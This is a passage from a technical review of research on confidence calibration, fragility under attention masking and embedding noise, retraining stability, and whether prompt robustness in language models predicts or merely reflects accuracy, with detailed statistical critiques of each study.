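Confidence scores can also change with the wording of a prompt even when the answer stays the same. To measure this, Xia and colleagues keep each question fixed and vary the instruction in ten ways, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They keep only the answers that mean the same as the answer to the default prompt, then calculate the standard deviation of those answers' confidence scores. Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation, so a score of 1 means confidence never changed.

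They tested ten confidence measures on 11 models. On two of their four datasets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about entities, many of them obscure), average robustness ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Confidence calculated from the probability of the whole answer scored 0.94 and 0.95, a typical shift of 0.06 or 0.05. The least robust measure was a small classifier that takes the model's internal state after the answer as input, with a typical shift of 0.11 on SciQ. A shift of that size could lower an answer's confidence from 0.85 to 0.74, so a system that withholds answers below 0.8 would show the answer under one instruction and withhold it under another.

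Most shifts were small, but a score can be stable because it is uninformative. Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 on PopQA and an ECE of 0.61, so it was consistently far from the models' accuracy. Another measure had a robustness of 0.97, but it used only the model's internal state after reading the question, so it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

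Rewording the request for confidence has a similar effect. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence score in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. That is fairly consistent, but correlation doesn't reflect a constant difference between the sets. If one wording always produced scores 0.1 higher, the correlation would be perfect, yet withholding answers below a fixed cutoff would remove different answers under each wording.

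Averaging over wordings could reduce such shifts. Wang and Zhang found that SteerConf, which compares stated confidence under varied prompts, had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions, at 0.826. But a method that averaged stated confidence over five answers to an unchanged prompt reached 0.825, so most of the benefit may come from asking more than once.

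## Fragile predictions found by masking attention heads and perturbing embeddings

Researchers can also keep a question's wording fixed and perturb a model's internal computation, by switching off some of its components or adding noise to its token embeddings. These experiments bear on input perturbation only by analogy. Liu and colleagues point out that a small shift in a hidden state can come from a slight variation in the input as well as from noise in the computation, but a random internal disturbance need not resemble the effect of any typo or paraphrase. The experiments are valuable mainly because one of them directly tests whether fragility predicts errors that uncertainty misses.

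### Masking attention heads

Kim and colleagues call their method Attention-Subnetwork Mutual Information (ASMI). Each layer of the models they tested has 32 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Many heads do overlapping work, so removing a few usually changes little. Kim and colleagues reason that a well-supported answer should stay the same when heads are removed, but an answer that depends on one or two heads may change.

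The model first generates an answer by always choosing the most probable token, and this answer stays fixed. In one layer, about 60 per cent of the way through the network, the method switches off each attention head with a probability of 0.15, which removes about five heads on average. The masked model reads the question and the fixed answer and produces a probability distribution at each token of the answer. The method repeats this for forty random masks and measures the disagreement among the forty distributions at each token by mutual information, as defined earlier.

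If two masks produce distributions of (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) over two possible tokens, the mutual information is 0.49 nats, but it is zero if both masks produce (0.5, 0.5).

With forty masks, the measure can also separate two equally confident predictions. Suppose the unmasked model gives a token a probability of 0.95. If all forty masks leave that probability unchanged, the mutual information is zero. If four masks reverse the distribution to (0.05, 0.95) and the rest leave it unchanged, the mutual information is 0.21. The second prediction is fragile, although its ordinary entropy is the same as the first's.

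When masked copies split between "sleep" and "sleeping", their predictions differ more in form than in meaning. The main version of ASMI therefore multiplies the mutual information by one minus the copies' average agreement, which counts similar tokens as partly the same. In the two-mask example with 0.49 nats, the score is 0.45 if the tokens are unrelated and 0.09 if their similarity is 0.8. An answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

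The masked runs share the layers below the mask, but they still take about 16 times the computation of a single run over the answer. On a set of questions about stories, the whole procedure took 6.4 seconds per question with Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.1 for the answer's probability alone and 8.7 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

### What fragility adds to confidence and entropy

Kim and colleagues used three datasets that supply a passage with each question. CoQA has conversational questions about stories, SQuAD has questions whose answers are phrases in a passage, and BabiQA has artificial puzzles about where people have moved, with one-word answers. As a control, they asked TriviaQA questions without any documents, so the model had to answer from memory. They used an automatic metric to judge which answers were right.

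They then ran the residual test, which removes the part of the fragility score that the answer's probability and entropy can predict. The table gives the remainder's AUROC for detecting errors, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 0.589 (0.547 to 0.627) | 0.603 (0.558 to 0.641) |
| CoQA | 0.549 (0.501 to 0.595) | 0.517 (0.472 to 0.560) |
| SQuAD, one set of masks | 0.550 (0.516 to 0.584) | 0.543 (0.504 to 0.586) |
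| SQuAD, another set of masks | 0.501 (0.466 to 0.535) | not reported |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.495 (0.465 to 0.524) | 0.511 (0.475 to 0.547) |

Kim and colleagues count this as a success in five of the six settings with passages, at AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60. One of the five is SQuAD on Qwen3-4B, where the result depended on which random masks they drew. Two others have intervals that barely exclude chance. The evidence is clear only on BabiQA, the artificial dataset. The practical gain is also small. Adding fragility to a model that already used probability and entropy raised its AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.02.

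The test may also leave some ordinary uncertainty in the residual. Kim and colleagues describe the test in terms of linear contributions, which suggests a straight-line fit, and a straight line can't fully remove a curved relationship. Suppose there are 100 answers at each entropy of 0, 1 and 2, with error rates of 0, 10 and 80 per cent, and that fragility is the square of entropy. Fragility then adds no information beyond entropy, yet the residual from a straight-line fit detects errors with an AUROC of 0.66, higher than any value in the table. The chance-level results on TriviaQA count against this explanation but don't exclude it, because the scores may be distributed differently there. Comparing answers with nearly equal probability and entropy would be a safer test.

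On three of the datasets, the entropy of the average masked prediction ranked answers almost exactly as ordinary entropy did, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.995. Any extra information must therefore come from the disagreement between masked copies, not from averaging over them. When Kim and colleagues flagged equal numbers of BabiQA answers by fragility and by entropy, each measure caught a statistically similar number of errors that the other missed, so fragility does not reveal a kind of error that entropy can't detect.

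### Confident but fragile answers

Kim and colleagues divided the answers at the median probability and the median fragility to see where the extra information lies. On BabiQA with Qwen3-4B, 31 per cent of the confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the confident and robust ones. In one error, the model answered "bedroom", while a minority of its masked copies gave the correct answer, "garden".

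These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because Kim and colleagues chose BabiQA for this analysis as the dataset where ASMI had the largest advantage over the answer's probability. On CoQA the gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 21 on BabiQA. The gap alone also can't show that fragility adds information, because confidence still varies within the upper half and the fragile answers there tend to be less confident. The gap was largest on TriviaQA, at 28 points, where the residual test found nothing.

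Kim and colleagues then tried using fragility to filter answers. They kept the more confident half of the answers, then rejected either the most fragile half of those or the half with the highest entropy. The table shows the share of the remaining answers that were wrong.

| Dataset | All confident answers | Most fragile half rejected | Highest-entropy half rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
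| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Any informative filter lowers the error rate by rejecting more answers, so the comparison with entropy matters more than the drop from the first column. On BabiQA, each filter kept 250 answers to the 1,000 questions. Fragility left 14 errors and entropy left 23, a difference of nine, and the difference on CoQA was also nine. Kim and colleagues found the same order whatever share of the confident answers they rejected, but those comparisons reuse the same answers and aren't independent confirmation. The table does not include the simpler alternative of raising the probability cutoff until only a quarter of the answers remain.

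Kim and colleagues also added fragility to a single selector that ranked all the answers by probability and entropy. Its error rate did not measurably change on any of the three datasets when it was set to accept 70, 80 or 90 per cent of answers. They explain that fragility is informative mainly among confident answers, so fitting a model to every answer dilutes it. This is plausible, because a selector that accepts most answers rejects mainly uncertain ones. If they are right, giving fragility more weight as confidence rises might help, but they don't report trying that.

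### Passages and memory

Kim and colleagues predicted that the method would fail on TriviaQA. Attention heads carry information from a passage to the answer, but earlier research locates remembered facts mainly in other parts of the network. Masking heads should therefore reveal when the model fails to use the passage, but not when it doesn't know a fact.

They also asked the SQuAD questions with and without their passages. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of errors and 1 is a perfect one, ASMI scored 0.034 lower than the answer's probability with the passage and 0.054 lower without it. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and they take this to reproduce the boundary within one dataset. But the two differences are close and their intervals overlap almost entirely, so the experiment does not show that removing the passage made ASMI worse relative to probability,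 and the TriviaQA result is stronger evidence for the boundary.

Another experiment shows why fragile predictions are not necessarily wrong. Kim and colleagues took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information in each dataset and switched off the eight attention heads that mattered most to each token. This flipped 25 per cent of the predictions on SQuAD and 63 per cent on TriviaQA, while tokens with the lowest mutual information almost never flipped. Predictions from memory were thus the most fragile, but their fragility gave no further information about correctness once confidence and entropy were known.

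A model can also be too robust to masking for the method to work well. Masking hardly changed Llama-2-7B's answers on BabiQA, including many of the wrong ones, and right and wrong answers had the same average mutual information, 0.002. The answer's probability, an ordinary measure of uncertainty, detected errors better than ASMI without the weighting for meaning, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.60.

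All these results come from a preprint on four base models with at most 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues chose base models because post-training changes what individual attention heads do, so the results may not carry over to post-trained assistants.

### Noise in the embeddings of a chain of reasoning

Adding noise to token embeddings comes closer to changing the input. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer processes it, and noise moves that vector to a point that usually corresponds to no token. *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this noise to find the weak steps in a written solution.

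They keep the solution fixed, add a little random noise to the embeddings of the question and the solution, and record how much each token's log probability varies over 20 repetitions. In an adversarial version, which needs only one perturbation, they move all the embeddings slightly in a direction that makes the written solution less probable and record how far each token's log probability falls. They treat each sentence as a step and give it the score of its most sensitive token.

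In one solution, Llama wrote that 216,000 equals 2⁴ × 3³ × 5³, when the first exponent should be 6. The wrong "4" was highly sensitive to noise. Token probability is a poorer guide to errors in such text because it is also low where several phrasings would work equally well. The least probable token in this solution was a harmless "we" at the start of a sentence.

Wen and colleagues argue that high sensitivity means the model is close to choosing a different token. In the two-class model from earlier, this sensitivity is the slope multiplied by $1-p$, so the score combines the slope with ordinary uncertainty. The score is 0.36 for input A and 0.19 for input B, which correctly ranks A as more fragile. Ranking by confidence gives the opposite order.

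However, their theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. This limit is the log-probability gap between the two tokens divided by the sensitivity. For A, the limit is about 11, but the actual distance is 0.2. High sensitivity can therefore show that a boundary is near, but a boundary may also be near when sensitivity is low.

To test the score, Wen and colleagues collected solutions with wrong final answers and had GPT-5.6 mark the first wrong step in each. A person checked 180 of these choices and agreed with 93.9 per cent. The researchers then counted how often the marked step ranked among the most uncertain 10 per cent. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on maths and logic problems, it did so in 35 to 45 per cent of solutions by adversarial sensitivity, and in 14 to 26 per cent by token entropy.

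The advantage was smaller with stronger models on graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-20b, adversarial sensitivity identified 32 per cent of first wrong steps, compared with 23 per cent for the best of the other methods, which adjusts token probabilities for alternatives with the same meaning. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 36 and 30 per cent. Each percentage is based on 100 solutions and has a margin of error of about 9 points.

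### Fragile correct steps

Wen and colleagues use the term "fragile correct steps" for steps that are right but that the model often gets wrong when it writes them again. They selected solutions in which every step was right, from questions on which at most 70 per cent of repeated answers agreed. For each step a method flagged, they had the model write the step again ten times from the same preceding text. GPT-5.6 judged each new version, and the share judged wrong is the step's regeneration risk.

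The table gives the highest risk among the 10 per cent of steps that each method flagged, averaged over 100 solutions. The margin of error is about 0.05. TokUR adds noise to the model's weights instead of the embeddings.

| Score used to flag steps | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Token entropy | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
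| TokUR | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Random embedding noise | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial embedding noise | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Adversarial noise was best in every column. When Wen and colleagues flagged 20 per cent of the steps, its lead over entropy on Llama shrank to 0.35 against 0.30 on both kinds of problem. The absolute risks are too high, because taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high by chance. If three flagged steps each had a true risk of 0.10, the highest of the three estimates would average 0.18. This inflates every row, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the figures.

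Regenerating a step from unchanged text measures how much the model's samples vary, which is a form of baseline uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity to embedding noise predicts sampling variation, but it doesn't show that rewording the problem would change these steps. Even when a fragile step was correct, the model may have been unsure what to write.

Wen and colleagues compare how well each score ranks steps, but they don't test whether sensitivity still predicts errors once probability and entropy are known. Their score includes the factor $1-p$, so it probably shares much of its information with probability. CCPS, a method described in *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), has a similar problem. It pushes a model's final hidden states in a damaging direction in five increments and trains a classifier to judge from the results whether the answer is right. The classifier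 also receives measurements of the undisturbed state, so good performance would not show that stability was responsible.

Sensitivity to embedding noise detected invented facts poorly. On celebrity biographies, its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for a method that compares several sampled biographies. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, which used a different kind of perturbation. In both cases, fragility was more useful when the model worked from text it was given than when it had to recall facts.

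Some reasoning errors were also stable. Qwen concluded that a tractor was the second newest vehicle from a statement that it was the second oldest, yet the wrong token was less sensitive than several harmless ones.

### Stability after retraining

An organisation that uses a language model to assess loans or patients may have to retrain it, for instance after a customer asks for their data to be deleted. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) examines which predictions would stay the same after retraining. The researchers turned rows of tables into sentences and fine-tuned 40 copies of the same model with different random seeds. On the Adult dataset, with 128 training examples, the copies had an average accuracy of 84 per cent, but 10 per cent of the people in the test received conflicting predictions.

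They tried to identify these cases from a single copy by sampling 30 points around an input's embedding. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the nearby points, the stability score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |f(x) - f(x_i)|$$

Suppose a model gives one applicant a probability of 0.95, and gives four nearby points 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35. The nearby points average 0.80 and differ from the applicant's probability by 0.15 on average, so the score is 0.80 minus 0.15, or 0.65. An applicant with 0.80 at every point gets a higher score, 0.80, even though the model is less confident about that applicant.

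The table shows the absolute rank correlation between each measure and how often pairs of the 40 copies disagreed about an input. The dropout method averages the predictions of copies with randomly removed weights.

| Dataset | Confidence | Dropout | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
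| Heart | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

On four of the six datasets, stability near the input predicted disagreement after retraining much better than confidence did. On Diabetes all three measures did well, and on German Credit confidence did slightly better.

The stability score equals the original confidence minus twice the average drop in probability at nearby points, with increases counted as zero. This is because a nearby point with a higher probability than the original contributes exactly $f(x)$ to the score, and one with a lower probability contributes $f(x)$ minus twice the drop. If the score predicts disagreement better than confidence does, the drops must add information. Hamman and colleagues also found that measures of local variation without the confidence term did worse than the full score, so neither confidence nor local variation was sufficient on its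 own.

Under the formula, the stability score can never exceed the confidence from which it starts. Yet Hamman and colleagues report that 22 per cent of test predictions had a confidence below 0.75 and a stability of at least 0.75, which should be impossible. Perhaps they calculated stability for the predicted class but took confidence from one fixed class. A probability of 0.05 for "yes" would then count as low confidence, although the prediction is a confident "no". That would make confidence look like a worse predictor than it is, and could explain some of the low correlations in the table. The discrepancy also casts doubt on their finding that 20 per cent of predictions were confident but unstable.

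Their theoretical guarantee has little force at the sample size they used. It states that a target model's probability is at least $S(x) - \epsilon$ with a chance of at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\epsilon^2}{32}\right)$$

For a prediction with a score of 0.8 to keep a probability above 0.5, $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.3. With 30 points, the formula then guarantees only an 8 per cent chance of this, and guaranteeing 95 per cent would take more than 1,000 points. The guarantee also applies only if $\epsilon$ exceeds a quantity that depends on how much the retrained models differ, which Hamman and colleagues acknowledge they can't compute directly. The case for the score therefore depends on the correlations.

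Hamman and colleagues also compared right and wrong predictions on about 100,000 hospital readmission records. Average stability was 0.87 for right predictions and 0.57 for wrong ones, while average confidence was 0.90 for right predictions and 0.80 for wrong ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, these averages and their published spreads would imply an AUROC of about 0.92 for stability and 0.63 for confidence. The stability figure is surprisingly high for a task with two classes, where anyone who can identify the wrong predictions can correct them by reversing them. A simple check would be to reverse the least stable predictions and measure the new accuracy.

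## Whether robustness predicts accuracy, or only reflects it

A hospital that starts using a classifier with a new scanner may have thousands of unlabeled images. It can't calculate the classifier's accuracy, but it can count how many predictions change when it rotates the images. If that count tracks accuracy, the hospital can choose between models, or notice a failing one, before anyone labels a case. But the count might track accuracy only because a model that is nearly always right, on both original and rotated images, must usually give the same answer for both.

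The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated. But calibration often fails on data from a new source, where the estimate is most needed.

### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, combined agreement with confidence. Suppose a classifier has confidence $p$ in its prediction for an image and confidence $p'$ in its prediction for a transformed copy. If the two predicted classes differ, its effective invariance on that image is zero. If they match, it is the geometric mean of the confidences:

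$$\mathrm{EI} = \sqrt{p\,p'}$$

If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.4 on the same photograph turned sideways, the score is 0.6. If it predicts "cat" for the turned copy, the score is zero, however confident it is in either prediction. A model's overall score is the average over all images.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on the standard validation images and on seven other sets, which included sketches, blurred photographs and paintings. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or removed its colour. These changes are larger than faint noise, so a score based on them measures more than local instability.

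Models with higher scores were more accurate. With rotation, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.91 to 0.93 on the four test sets for which Deng and colleagues compared measures in detail. (They put accuracy on a log-odds scale, which spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent.) With colour removed, the correlation was above 0.82 on every set. A standard distance between the two output distributions had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on the validation images, negative because a larger distance means less invariance. But on three harder sets, that correlation was between −0.30 and 0.13. Deng and colleagues explain that hard images often produce flat distributions, which stay close together even when the predicted class changes.

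Average confidence tracked accuracy on the validation images but not closely on the unfamiliar sets. On those sets, agreement alone correlated with accuracy less strongly than the combined score did, so both confidence and agreement seem to help. But if a model never changes its prediction under rotation, its score depends only on confidence, which was the poorer predictor. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that networks designed to be invariant to rotation may not follow the trend.

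The score also depends on temperature, which does not affect accuracy. The correlation was still high even though the 150 models were trained in many different ways, some with label smoothing.

On the two hardest sets, where 83 of the models were less than 20 per cent accurate, the rank correlation fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Most models trained only on ImageNet were scattered at the low end, while those trained on more data formed a rising line. The score therefore separated the two groups better than it ranked models within the weaker one. Training for invariance can also weaken the link between robustness and accuracy. Fourteen versions of one network trained on heavily altered images followed the trend on two test sets but not on a third.

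A hospital with one model and changing data needs to know whether the score tracks that model's accuracy as the data change. Deng and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. For each of six classifiers, they compared the score with accuracy over many sets of corrupted images and found a correlation above 0.90. But these sets contain the same photographs with different kinds and amounts of damage, and heavy damage lowers almost any measure of performance. They compared the score with average confidence only across models, so the experiment doesn't show which works better for monitoring one model.

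In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each input and measured the share that received the model's most common prediction. If the model predicts four stars for seven copies of a product review, five stars for two and three stars for one, the score is 0.7. The score, which later versions of the paper call neighbourhood invariance, does not use the model's confidence.

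Ng and colleagues tested 3,222 models on images, product reviews and pairs of sentences, with more than 100 combinations of training and test data. Their measure beat the alternatives in all but one combination of experiment and evaluation metric. It requires only a model's predictions, whereas many older measures require the model's weights or training data.

Two details of the design limit what this shows. In three of the eight groups of models, some models were trained on partly random labels, because accuracy would otherwise have varied too little. Ng and colleagues write that such labels also make predictions less smooth, so the labels could produce part of the correlation by lowering both accuracy and smoothness. Ng and colleagues also converted scores into predicted accuracies by fitting a line to other models tested on the same data. Fitting that line requires labels for the test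 data, and anyone who has them can measure the new model's accuracy directly. Ranking models by score doesn't require labels.

*Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues, 2023) measures whether language models give equivalent answers to careful, manually written paraphrases of factual questions. It combines this consistency with other measures that earlier work had linked to accuracy. The combination makes sense for prediction, but its success can't be credited to consistency alone.

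*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) presents neighbourhood invariance as a way to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data when labels are scarce. The paper argues that a model that treats all versions of an input as one case has a simpler problem to learn, and so should generalise better. Newer experiments on language models mostly test the reverse relationship, whether accuracy already determines robustness.

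### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 95 per cent on each of two versions of a 100-question test. Only five answers are wrong on each version, so at most five right answers can become wrong and five wrong ones right. No more than 10 per cent of the questions can change. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, up to 80 per cent can. In general, if accuracy is $a$ on both versions, the largest possible share is

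$$2\min(a,\,1-a)$$

The limit is highest at 50 per cent accuracy and falls again at lower accuracies, because a model that is nearly always wrong also has little room to change.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness depends mainly on how well a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They ran each question under 24 conditions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of formatting noise and two temperatures. A question counted as robust only if all 24 outputs matched. Performance explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in robustness, a correlation of 0.96.

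The limit on changes can't explain this result by itself. With 24 versions of each question and an accuracy of $a$, every error could fall on a different question, so the share of robust questions could be as low as $1-24(1-a)$. That minimum is 28 per cent at an accuracy of 97 per cent and zero below about 96 per cent. On IMDB, the models had accuracies of 95 to 97 per cent, and 81 to 94 per cent of questions were robust, far above the minimum.

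Ashury-Tahan and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but they compare their results with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model with accuracy $a$ has probability $a$ of answering each version of each question correctly, so its chance of 24 right answers is $a^{24}$. That chance is 33 to 54 per cent on IMDB and almost zero for accuracies under 80 per cent. The models were much more consistent than this, which the researchers take as evidence that high accuracy alone doesn't explain the robustness.

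But the baseline is too easy to beat, because it treats all questions as equally hard. Consider a model that knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions and guesses afresh each time on the other 20. Its accuracy is 85 per cent, and its answers match across all 24 versions on 80 per cent of the questions. The baseline is 2 per cent. The whole gap arises because the model knows some answers and not others. As the number of known answers rises, accuracy and consistency rise together in a straight line, so measuring consistency gives no further information once accuracy is known.

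Real models don't have to behave this way. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every version of those 20 questions would be 80 per cent accurate and perfectly consistent. The correlation therefore shows that wrong answers in this experiment seldom stayed the same across all 24 versions. Some may have varied through sampling alone, because the versions included temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6 and the experiment didn't measure a noise floor.

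ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, includes results at low accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite its correlation of 0.91 between datasets to support their argument. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies between versions. The table gives results for six of the 14 models on an easy dataset (WikiTableQuestions) and a hard one (FinQA).

| Model | Easy: performance | Easy: robustness | Hard: performance | Hard: robustness |
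|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Llama 3.1 8B performs worst of the 14 models on the hard dataset, but it also ranks as the most robust because its score is almost always zero and so can't vary much. The correlation between performance and robustness on that dataset is −0.11 across all 14 models and 0.61 without Llama 3.1 8B. Consistent failure can therefore look like robustness when an experiment compares scores rather than answers.

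Accuracy is also a poor predictor of robustness when models are about equally accurate. On IMDB, accuracies differed by only two points, while robustness differed by 13. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but 78 per cent of questions were robust for the larger model and 56 per cent for the smaller. This difference in robustness is too large to be due to chance, even with 100 questions.

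Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could pay less attention to measuring robustness, since it will improve as performance does. This is a reasonable forecast of average progress on a task, but poor advice for someone choosing a model. A developer who knows only that a sentiment model is 97 per cent accurate can't tell whether it would give inconsistent answers for six reviews in a hundred or for 19. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out proprietary models and adversarial attacks.

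### Separating brittleness from difficulty

A measure that adjusts for accuracy would avoid much of this problem. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, provide one by applying the law of total variance to whole benchmarks. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

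The difficulty term is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The brittleness term is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The brittleness score is the brittleness term's share of the total.

Suppose that, of 100 questions in two versions, a model gets 76 right both times, 16 wrong both times and 8 right only once. Accuracy is 80 per cent, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The eight questions it gets right only once each have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.02. The brittleness score is 0.02 divided by 0.16, or 12.5 per cent.

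Dividing by the total matters because the total shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. At a brittleness score of 50 per cent, two randomly chosen versions of a question would differ in correctness 24 per cent of the time for a model with 60 per cent accuracy, but only about 5 per cent of the time for a model with 95 per cent accuracy. A plain count of changes would make the more accurate model look much more robust, although the two are equally brittle relative to how much their correctness could vary.

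Romanou and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Llama and Qwen3. They added typos and extra spaces, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted personas and emotional phrases, and paraphrased questions. Brittleness accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They conclude that robustness can't be inferred from average performance.

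Their accuracy figures support this more directly. The table gives each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks and its largest loss, in percentage points, from two kinds of change.

| Model | Original accuracy | Largest loss, typos and spacing | Largest loss, padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 |
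| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B had almost the same accuracy on the original prompts, but adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy nearly nine times as much as Claude Opus 4.5's. The table covers prompts without worked examples, where Llama 3.1-8B had the largest average loss, at 21.6 points. When the prompts included worked examples, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.3 points. Both losses are well above the 12 per cent that the *perturber* paper cites from this work. They understate how many answers changed, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones.

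The brittleness score also counts variation between repeated runs, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. The altered questions seem to have been fair. A model judge found that only 5 of 2,400 had lost information needed for the answer, and it agreed with human annotators 94 per cent of the time on a smaller sample.

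Guessing also raises the brittleness score. If a model guesses independently on every version of a question, no question is consistently easier than another, and its brittleness is 100 per cent. Brittleness accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute these high scores to saturation, meaning that models have already learned the material and differ mainly in how they handle the format. That is plausible for MMLU, but guessing is a better explanation for GPQA, because Llama 3.3-70B, which both papers tested, was only 46 per cent accurate on it in the experiment by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

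Some failures have little to do with knowledge or difficulty. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming problems, models copied the stray spaces into their code, as in "numbe r", so the code didn't run even when its logic was right. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy but did little for its robustness, with the average loss from three kinds of word-level change falling only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

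### Good prompts and stable prompts

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared individual instructions instead of models. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. Two rewrites paraphrased the instruction, and the others added irrelevant background, changed the style, made the wording vaguer or introduced typos. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

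Instructions with higher average scores had more stable scores. If $\mu$ is the mean over an instruction's 11 versions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the fitted line is

$$\mu = 93.6 - 1.083\,\sigma$$

and it explains 70 per cent of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law.

However, both quantities come from the same scores, so a few damaged answers will lower the mean and raise the standard deviation together. Suppose every version of an instruction would score 93.6, but rewriting lowers six of the eleven scores by 20 points each. The mean is then 82.7 and the standard deviation is 10.0, which is almost exactly on the line. If the loss is 40 points, the result is again almost on the line. This pattern appears whenever answers start near a common ceiling and rewriting mostly does harm, even if quality and stability have no deeper connection.

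The strength of the relationship is also uncertain. Xie and colleagues split the instructions at the median of their mean scores and at the median of their standard deviations. If the two measures were unrelated, about 3,000 instructions would be both high-scoring and stable, but they found 3,247. If the measures were normally distributed and as strongly correlated as reported, there would be about 4,900. A minority of instructions with very low and very variable scores may therefore produce most of the correlation. The same split implies that about 2,750 instructions were stable but scored below the median.

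The scoring method may also have affected the spread. The judge saw all 11 answers together with the original instruction, and was prompted to use the full range of scores and to score answers differently even when they differed only subtly. An answer that suited a rewritten instruction could lose points for not suiting the original.

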